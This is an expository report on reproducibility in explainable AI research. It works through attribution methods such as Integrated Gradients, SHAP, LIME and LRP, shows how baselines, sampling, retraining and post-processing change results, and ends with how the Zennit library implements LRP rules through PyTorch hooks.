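# Reproducibility in explainable AI research and the role of shared software for dataset-wide analysis

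## What an explanation study does and what it means to repeat one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show why a trained model produces its outputs. Most of the work concerns deep neural networks, which have millions of learned parameters, too many for anyone to understand by reading them individually. Researchers therefore use additional software to explain the network's predictions. The explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn over the image as a heatmap. Researchers usually go on to score the explanations themselves and draw conclusions from those scores. A study is reproducible if they, or anyone else, would reach the same conclusions by repeating it.

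### The stages of a study

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether popular attribution methods depend on the model they are supposed to explain. The researchers computed heatmaps for the predictions of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They then progressively replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. If a method reflects the model, its maps should change greatly once the weights are random. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed nearly the same however many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail this test cannot help debug a model.

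| Stage | In Adebayo and colleagues | What a second run has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet photographs | The images, and how the code resizes and crops them |
| Trained model | Inception v3 | The exact learned weights |
| Attribution method and settings | Gradients, GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and others | The output under explanation, the reference input, the number of steps, the amount of noise |
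| Post-processing | Scaling to the range −1 to 1, with or without signs | Every operation, in order |
| Score | Rank correlation and two measures of image similarity | The formula and the code behind it |
| Conclusion | Two methods pass, two fail, the rest are mixed | The claim, within some tolerance |

Some of these rows are worth writing down even though they look trivial. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) changed only the routine that resizes images before they reach a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

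The choice of which output to explain is just as easy to overlook. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A feature can raise the probability of "bird" by lowering the logit of "aeroplane", so attributions for the probability and for the logit can differ. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a study of heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) made every method explain the raw logit and marked any method that could not as invalid. Some papers are less explicit about which output they explain.

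Details of post-processing can also change the results. A colour image has three channels, so most methods return three numbers per pixel, which post-processing must reduce to one. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for a recent type of image network, gives a formula that adds the three numbers and then takes the absolute value. Under this rule, a pixel with channel scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 gets zero. If the code takes absolute values before adding, the same pixel gets 1.0 and may move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

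An explanation study can draw a conclusion about a method, as the 2018 study did, or about a model. An attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one prediction for one input, so a general claim about a model's behaviour needs many attributions. Dataset-wide analysis means computing explanations for many samples and looking for patterns among them, for instance by clustering the heatmaps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open packages for this work: Zennit computes the attributions, CoRelAy analyses them and ViRelAy displays the results.

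### The main families of attribution method

Anders and colleagues sort attribution methods into four families. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, which measures how much a small change in the feature would change the prediction. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. Perturbation methods cover or alter part of the input and record how the output changes, without using derivatives.

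Surrogate methods approximate the network near one input with a simpler model. LIME fits a small interpretable model, often a linear one. SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features from a reference value to their actual value in some order, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over the possible orders. Propagation methods pass the prediction score back layer by layer until it reaches the input. The best known are the variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), whose rules keep the total constant from one layer to the next.

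Integrated Gradients (IG), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, belongs to the gradient family. It gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

- x is the input and xᵢ its i-th feature, for example one colour value of one pixel.
- x′ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs and an all-zero vector for text.
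- F is the network output under explanation.
- α runs from 0 to 1, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the point that fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline this is the same photograph at brightness α.
- ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with feature i at that point.

The integral averages the gradient along the straight path from baseline to input. The factor in front multiplies that average by the change in feature i along that path.

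The gradient at the input can miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient assigns zero attribution to the only feature. IG with a baseline of 0 instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, IG attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

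Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the path. In the toy network, 5 points give an attribution of 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and using more points if they do not.

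### Rank correlation

To put a number on how similar two heatmaps are, Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which two attributions put the features. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 little relation. Suppose a method scores four features before and after someone randomises the network:

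| Feature | Before | Rank | After | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −0.1 | 3 | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −0.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of features. Here that is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2, so the two maps agree only weakly. Without the minus signs, both columns put the features in the order A, D, B, C, and the correlation is 1.

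Something similar happened to IG in the 2018 study. When the maps were shown as absolute values, those from the randomised Inception network stayed similar to the original, and a reader could still make out the bird. When the signs were kept, the correlation went to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether IG passes the test therefore depends on a post-processing step that another paper might not mention. Readers can see this dependence only because Adebayo and colleagues reported both versions.

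### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use "repeat", "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely. This report follows the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have held up. A team repeats its own study when it gets the result again with the same setup. A different team reproduces the study if it gets the result using the original team's artifacts (code, data and scripts), and replicates it if it gets the result using artifacts it developed independently.

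The meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in older papers can depend on the date. ACM swapped its definitions of the two terms to match usage in other sciences, and badges issued up to 14 May 2020 carry the old sense (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Adebayo and colleagues promised code "to replicate our findings", but in the current terms, a team that ran it would be reproducing them.

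For the 2018 study, a repeat means that the same authors run their own scripts again. The numbers may still change a little, because the test uses random weights, which change with each run unless the code fixes the seed. A reproduction means that another laboratory downloads the code and runs it. This shows that the published numbers come from the published code, but it would not reveal a bug in that code. In a replication, the second laboratory writes its own attribution and randomisation code from the description in the paper. It is unlikely to repeat a bug from the original code, but it has to guess every setting the paper leaves out. When the results disagree, it may be hard to tell whether the cause is a bad guess or a bug in either laboratory's code.

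For all three, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires the numbers to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, but they need not be identical. It adds that differences should not change the main claims.

The last condition can fail even when the numbers agree. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the randomisation test on an Inception model at Facebook AI. They do not describe their paper as a replication, but it is close to one. Their rank correlation for IG also fell to near zero once they had randomised the last layer. They then removed the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) from the formula. That factor does not depend on the network. With a black baseline it is the photograph itself, so the photograph's outlines appear in the heatmap whatever the weights are. Without the factor,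 the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the originals (an image-comparison score) was roughly half what it was with the factor. On a text classifier, both versions of IG responded to randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues had suspected that the input dominates the product, but a reader of their 2018 paper could still conclude that IG behaves like an edge detector. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that it does not necessarily do so.

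Using the test on a new model neither reproduces nor replicates the measurements on Inception. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier of plant diseases, reports that the classifier's GradCAM maps become nearly uniform after randomisation. This result is useful to people who work with that classifier.

### Why an explanation is harder to check than a prediction

A classifier's test set comes with labels, so its accuracy can be measured as the share of cases in which the prediction matches the label. Attributions have no such labels, and although one can work out what each feature contributed in a linear model from its weights, the correct attribution for a trained deep network is usually unknown. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) identifies this as the central difficulty in evaluating attributions, and notes that papers work around it by using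 different datasets, models and protocols.

In some cases there may be no single correct answer. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each feature half because the output rises only once both features have been raised, whichever goes first. Both computations are right, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one "somewhat subjective". *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broader form of this problem, in which one prediction can have many explanations that contradict each other.

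Researchers would like to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, as distinct from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a strange heatmap has two possible causes. The model may be using the wrong part of the image, or the explanation may be wrong about a model that works well, and nobody can tell which just by looking at the heatmap.

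So researchers use proxies such as pixel flipping, in which they remove pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and track how the output falls. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does this for the VGG16 image classifier, replacing 112 pixels at a time with the image mean and tracking the class logit. A steep fall counts as evidence that the map identifies what the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that the output may fall merely because the network has never seen such a damaged picture. They reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of damaging the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

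Comparison with a map made without any information about the model helps somewhat. *AgroVisNet* also scores the reverse procedure, which adds pixels back in order of importance, and its two attribution methods reach 0.932 and 0.925. A random order reaches 0.902, which makes the first two scores much less impressive than they look alone. Kuturin and colleagues found that the result also depends on the model. No heatmap beat a random one on a detector that missed nearly all edited photographs, while twelve of seventeen did on a better detector. They also had masks of the regions that an editing tool was asked to change, but these do not supply the missing labels, because a detector can rely on traces anywhere in the frame and, for one of the image generators, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask.

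A claim about a model is stronger when evidence from outside the explanation supports it. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, with a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. Their explanations of the underlying image representation highlighted text printed on the scans. Relying on that text would be Clever Hans behaviour, in which a model makes a correct prediction for a wrong reason. The error rates were consistent with this, as the classifier made no mistakes on images from one source but had a false positive rate of 40% on images from the other. Calculating these rates required only labels and a record of each image's source, so a fault in the attribution code could not have produced them.

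Most heatmaps come without that kind of support, so a software error can pass for a finding. A programmer might accidentally leave the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) out of an IG implementation. The program would still run, and the heatmaps would look reasonable. In the randomisation test they would even look better than those of Adebayo and colleagues, because they are the maps that Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed on purpose. The programmer could publish the result as a discovery about IG. A completeness check would normally catch this mistake, because the attributions would no longer add up to the change in the output. It would not catch code that assigns the right total to the wrong pixels, and plain gradients, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation have no such total to check.

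## Variation from settings, random sampling and retraining

Two laboratories can run the same correct code and still get different attributions because they chose different settings, their software drew different random samples, or each laboratory trained its own copy of the model. Differences between software libraries are a further source of variation.

### Baselines, step counts and background data

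The two-feature function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows how much an IG attribution depends on the baseline. Its output at (2, 3) is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the path to the input consists of the points (2α, 3α). Along it the gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so x₂ also gets 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), the points are (1 + α, 1 + 2α). The gradient for x₁ now averages 2 over a change of 1, and the gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 over a change of 2, so the attributions are 2 and 3. The same steps work for any other baseline:

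| Method | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| IG | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IG | (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| IG | (3, 1) | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | none | 6 | 6 | 12 |

All four IG results pass the completeness check, because each sum equals 6 minus the output at the baseline. They differ because each explains a different change in the output. If a paper names IG but not the baseline, readers cannot tell which change it explained.

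Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at the input, here (3, 2), by the input. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, this matches IG with a zero baseline when the model is nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales the output by the same number. The product x₁x₂ does not meet this condition, because doubling both features quadruples the output, and the two methods differ by a factor of two.

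With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ gets a score of zero because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. On a photograph with a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates the problem on an ImageNet classifier and proposes expected gradients, which replace the single baseline with many drawn from a dataset. Dark pixels also get scores near zero, and in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) the heatmaps mostly miss dark objects. A baseline of random noise avoids this, but the network was not trained on images of pure noise, so its output for such a baseline may mean very little. The choice of baseline can also change the sign of a score, as the (3, 1) row shows. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution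 Methods* (2025) gives a three-feature example in which one baseline produces only positive IG scores and a badly placed one does not.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) shows the size of the effect on a real network. It proposes a variant of IG and compares it with plain IG and an older variant, Guided IG, using 500 ImageNet photographs, the ResNet18 classifier and a faithfulness score called DiffID, for which higher is better.

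| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.1564 | 0.2540 | 0.3453 |
| Mean colour | 0.2720 | 0.3320 | 0.3247 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0.3036 | 0.2884 | 0.3138 |

The score for plain IG nearly doubles between the first row and the last. The order of the three methods is different in every row, so a researcher who tested only one baseline could report any of three rankings. Some of the gaps are small (0.007 between the top two with the mean colour) and might reverse with a different set of 500 photographs, but chance is much less likely to explain the change in plain IG.

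The number of steps also affects the result, although here the attributions converge on a correct answer as steps are added. So does the placement of the points. For x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, 5 equally spaced points ending at the input give each feature 3.6, while a single point in the middle of the path gives the exact answer, 3. A reader therefore needs to know both the number of steps and the rule for placing the points. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of steps until the attributions stopped changing much. They settled on 1,500 for two tabular datasets, several times as many as the inventors of IG usually needed.

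In SHAP, the baseline's role is filled by background data, a set of rows that supply values for any feature the software switches off. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the attributions are (3, 3) if the background is the single row (0, 0), and (2, 3) if it is the single row (1, 1). With both rows, they are the average, (2.5, 3).

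The mix of rows in the background matters when one class is rare. Suppose a model predicts a 0.7 risk of death for a patient. If the average prediction on the background is 0.1, because most background patients survived, the attributions add up to 0.6. If half of the background patients died and the average is 0.5, they add up to 0.2. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the SHAP values of the rare class, and recommends balancing it. This is an overestimate only if a balanced group is the right comparison. A doctor who wants to know why this patient is at greater risk than the typical patient should use the unbalanced background.

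### Noise from random sampling

LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions for many randomly altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, draws subsets of the features instead. For each subset, it keeps the input's values for those features and fills in the others from the background data. It then fits a linear model with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The software can try all 2⁷ = 128 subsets of 7 features, but it usually has to sample from the 65,536 subsets of 16 features.

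Halving the sampling error of an average takes four times as many samples. If one random draw has variance σ², the sum of n independent draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√n. The error in regression coefficients, which are not simple averages, falls at the same rate once the sample is large.

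Small sampling errors can change a feature ranking. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.28, and a single draw for either has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 independent draws for each feature, the standard error of each score is about 0.016, and the features are ranked in the wrong order in roughly 19% of runs. With 4,000 draws each, this falls to about 4%.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how much SHAP values change with the choice of background rows. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, using records of 44,918 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed the SHAP values of 13,476 patients with each one. The total variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153.31 with 100 rows to 11.21 with 1,000.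 Using ten times as many rows should reduce the variance 10-fold. Across the 21 variables reported, it fell between 5-fold and 23-fold, with a median of 13-fold.

The ranking of the variables stabilised more slowly. Agreement between runs rose from 0.432 with 100 rows to 0.644 with 1,000, on a strict measure where 1 means neighbouring variables always keep the same order. Variables at the top and bottom of the ranking moved less than those in the middle. The least stable size tested was 100 rows, the number suggested in the SHAP documentation. Yuan and colleagues used one dataset and one network, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

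Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the background at 100 rows and tried more datasets and models. They explained each prediction five times with different random backgrounds, which gives ten pairs of runs, and checked whether each pair differed by more than a threshold taken from randomly generated explanations. Almost no pairs exceeded the threshold when the difference was measured by the overall distance between the scores. However, up to 49% of pairs exceeded it on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, when the comparison used which three features came first. Small shifts in the scores are enough to reorder features with similar scores, as in the example above.

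With a neural network called FT-Transformer on the same dataset, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. Choosing the background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations, and on Give Me Some Credit their explanations sometimes varied more than those of uncertain predictions.

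### Retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling the background did on the datasets with 988 and 392 rows, but resampling changed them more on the two with about 45,000 rows. This makes sense, since models trained on less data tend to vary more from seed to seed.

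If two models are equally accurate but rely on different features, both explanations can be faithful and still disagree. Bensmail (2026) studied this in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, using a public collection of gene measurements from tumours and normal tissue. The models were logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. They include a penalty on large weights, which is stronger when a setting called C is smaller. Bensmail fitted a model for each of 100 values of C, from 0.001 to 1,000, on each of 100 splits of the data into training and test patients, for a total of 10,000 models.

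Within each split, Bensmail used SHAP and LIME separately to explain every model on the same 200 test patients, then averaged each method's attributions. SHAP needs no random sampling for logistic regression, and the penalised fit has only one optimum for given data and C, so any difference between two SHAP results in the same split comes from C. The 200 patients were borderline cases, to which another model had given a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, so the averages may not describe more typical patients.

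The strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, with an overall average of 98.4%. With LIME, the top 50 genes at the two ends of the penalty range had a Jaccard index (genes on both lists divided by genes on either) of 0.505, which corresponds to about 34 shared genes. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised models. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

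The strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, which is a reason to prefer them if only accuracy matters. But few researchers would expect a difference of a fifth of a percentage point to change their list of genes. The explanations may differ because genes whose activity rises and falls together can replace each other in a model. When Bensmail compressed the data into uncorrelated components, the explanations no longer separated into groups. This fits the idea but does not prove it, because the compression also discarded much of the data.

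Researchers usually try a grid of C values, and some average the explanations over the whole grid. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who averaged in this way, first with a grid centred on 0.01 and then with one centred on 10. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points between the two grids. Each researcher set aside the genes that all the models had in common and picked the ten best of the rest for further study. On average, only 2.4 of the ten were the same for both grids.

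Other types of model behaved differently on the same data. Gradient-boosted trees gave nearly the same explanation whatever the random seed. For a deep network, the SHAP explanations from two to seven runs in every 100 usually formed a separate group, and some runs had attributions that were nearly the reverse of others. These runs were about as accurate as the rest. The reversal may matter less than it seems, because SHAP was used to explain a logit, and adding the same amount to both logits changes the attributions for either one but not the probabilities. When LIME was used to explain the probability, the runs formed a single group.

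Bensmail also rebuilt a 2021 study by Lewis and Kemp that predicted from gene activity whether a tumour would resist radiation. The rebuilt version used public records of 915 tumours and 22,835 genes, and Bensmail refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Two refits shared about nine of their top 50 genes, a Jaccard index of 0.099. Each refit had its own test patients, so Bensmail checked whether the change of patients caused the disagreement. The disagreement came from the models, since two refits explained on the same 40 patients had an index of only 0.108, while one refit explained on two separate groups of 40 had an index of 0.887.

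Bensmail averaged the 20 explanations to produce a list of the top 50 genes. None of these genes was in the top 50 of every refit, and the closest refit's top 50 contained 23 of them. This case is weaker evidence about equally accurate models than the first because the refits varied in AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes. Their AUROC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883 and averaged 0.813, compared with 0.85 in the original. The list is also Bensmail's reconstruction, so it does not show that the genes Lewis and Kemp published are wrong.

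### When methods disagree about one model

The attribution method stayed the same in all of these cases. Krishna and colleagues studied how different methods can disagree about the same prediction of the same model, which they called the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into it. They then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a dataset of news articles and a dataset of photographs.

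Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a risk score on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Sampling noise can explain little of this disagreement, because they increased the sample sizes until the attributions settled, and with only seven features they could run KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets.

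Two correct methods can rank features in opposite orders. For the function x₁x₂, the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2), which ranks x₁ first. IG with a baseline of (1, 1) gives (2, 3), which ranks x₂ first, so the rank correlation is −1. Both results are correct because the gradient measures the effect of small changes at the input, while IG measures each feature's contribution to the whole change from the baseline.

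The pattern on the tabular data looks similar. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with IG. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, but the first two methods measure sensitivity, while the other two multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

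On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.8977, while IG and SmoothGrad had 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP scored a small number of image regions, whereas IG and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, so the gap does not show that the first two are more reliable. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the 2022 results from Krishna and colleagues as a median rank correlation below 0.5. The main text of their paper contains no such median, and the results vary so much between datasets and pairs of methods that a single figure would not be very informative.

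Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent, and that choosing the correct method usually amounts to choosing which assumptions one prefers. If two laboratories get different heatmaps because one used gradients and the other used IG, that is therefore not a failure to reproduce, as it would be if both had used IG with the same weights, output, baseline and steps.

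The disagreement still matters because a claim that a model relies mainly on one feature is weaker if only one method supports it, and researchers can choose the method that gives the result they like. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network, 32% of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition better. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training the model itself so that different methods agree about it. That agreement is partly a product of the training, so it is not independent evidence that either method is faithful.

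### What fixed seeds and shared defaults remove or hide

A seed makes the software draw the same random numbers on every run. If a second laboratory uses the original seeds, data and software versions, it should get the same background rows and, if it retrains, the same model. Any remaining difference probably comes from the code or the hardware. But Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for choosing subsets in KernelSHAP had no effect when there were too many subsets to try them all.

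Fixing the seed does not reduce the sampling error. In the example where the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, a shared seed would give every laboratory the same leading feature, and no one would notice that another seed might give a different one. More samples reduce the error, and repeated runs with different seeds show how large it is. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. This can be slow, as one run over 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

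Some ways of making results stable change what SHAP computes. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, replacing the background data with a few K-Means cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the centres define a different background, so the explanations can differ from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was randomly chosen rows.

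Shared defaults remove accidental mismatches, such as one laboratory using a black baseline and another a blurred one because neither paper specified the baseline. Integrated gradients (IG) uses no random numbers, so two laboratories with the same baseline and number of steps will get almost identical results. If that baseline is black, both will give black pixels a score of zero. If the default number of steps is too low, both will also have the same numerical error. A completeness check can reveal the numerical error but not the problem with black pixels.

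Retraining is harder to deal with because the solution depends on what the study claims. Publishing the trained weights removes the problem if the claim is about one particular model. But if the claim is about which genes matter in cancer, other equally accurate models are relevant evidence, and sharing one set of weights hides them. Default settings can hide them too. The popular software library scikit-learn sets C to 1 unless the user changes it, and in Bensmail's data this value produced a weakly penalised model in all 100 splits. Laboratories that kept the default would agree with one another, but HMGCS2 would probably be missing from all their lists.

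## How attribution software computes an explanation

Attribution libraries usually compute gradients with the automatic differentiation built into PyTorch or TensorFlow, the frameworks in which researchers write and train neural networks. As a network processes an input, PyTorch records every operation in a graph. It then works back through the graph from output to input, combining the derivatives of the operations by the chain rule. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while attribution uses those with respect to the input features.

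A single neuron with inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1) computes a weighted sum of 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. In the backward pass, the derivative of ReLU is 1 and the derivatives of the weighted sum are (3, −1), so the gradient is (3, −1) and gradient times input is (3, −2). IG repeats the backward pass at each point on its path and averages the gradients. The library can use the framework's derivatives unchanged for these methods. LRP is harder to implement because it replaces the derivative at each layer with its own rule.

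### The LRP rules

The quantity that LRP passes backwards is called relevance. Each neuron receives some relevance from the layer above and distributes it among the neurons that feed into it. Under the conservation principle, a neuron distributes exactly as much as it receives, so the relevance of the input features adds up to the output under explanation. The basic rule, LRP-0, distributes relevance in proportion to each input's contribution:

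Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (bⱼ + Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) ] × Rⱼ

- Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and Rᵢ is the relevance that neuron i in the lower layer collects from all the neurons it feeds.
- aᵢ is the activation (output value) of neuron i.
- wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j.
- bⱼ is the bias, a constant that neuron j adds to its weighted sum.

In the example, the contributions are 3 and −2 and the output is 1, so the basic rule gives (3, −2). *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, the documentation of a package for the R language, notes that biases make conservation approximate. With a bias of 1, the neuron's output would be 2. The two features would still get 3 and −2, which add up to 1, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1.

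The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, matching its sign. This matters when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a hidden neuron receives a relevance of 1 and its contributions are 3 and −2.9, the basic rule passes on 30 and −29. The epsilon rule shrinks these values but loses some relevance.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the weights (3, −1) become (6, −1), the contributions become 6 and −2, and their sum becomes 4. The features get 6/4 and −2/4 of the relevance, or (1.5, −0.5). As γ grows, the result approaches that of the z⁺ rule, which uses only w⁺. The alpha-beta rule distributes positive and negative contributions separately. The flat rule ignores both weights and activations and gives every input an equal share.

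| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive weights only (z⁺) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A paper that says only "we used LRP" could have used the rule in any row. Checking the sum of the relevances would not help a reader work out which one, since six of the seven rules conserve relevance. The choice of rule also affects what a heatmap can show. A heatmap made with the basic rule shows that x₂ lowered the output, but with the positive-weights rule x₂ looks irrelevant.

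A method's name does not reliably identify what was computed. Anders and colleagues point out that the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input, and that Excitation Backprop is equivalent to the z⁺ rule of LRP. Two papers can therefore use different names for the same computation, or use the name LRP for different ones.

Researchers usually combine several rules in one network. For image classifiers, Anders and colleagues describe a recommended combination that uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule for pixels in the first layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also follows a published recommendation, but uses the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. It warns that the epsilon rule may give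 noisy attributions in very deep networks.

### How Zennit replaces the gradient

Zennit carries out LRP inside PyTorch's ordinary backward pass. It does this with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs at fixed moments, such as just before a layer processes its input. For each layer that has a rule, the sequence is as follows:

1. Before the layer runs, a hook inserts an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged, in front of the layer. Zennit attaches a backward hook to this operation.
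2. After the layer has run, another hook attaches a backward hook to the layer's output.
3. During the backward pass, the hook at the output stores the incoming gradient. Zennit has already modified the layers above, so this "gradient" is in fact the relevance of the layer's outputs.
4. When the backward pass reaches the identity operation, the hook there applies the LRP rule to the stored relevance and overwrites the gradient that PyTorch has just computed.

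For the single neuron with γ = 1, PyTorch computes (3, −1) and Zennit replaces it with (1.5, −0.5). PyTorch then passes these numbers down to the next layer as it would any gradient. At the input, PyTorch returns the LRP attribution in place of the gradient.

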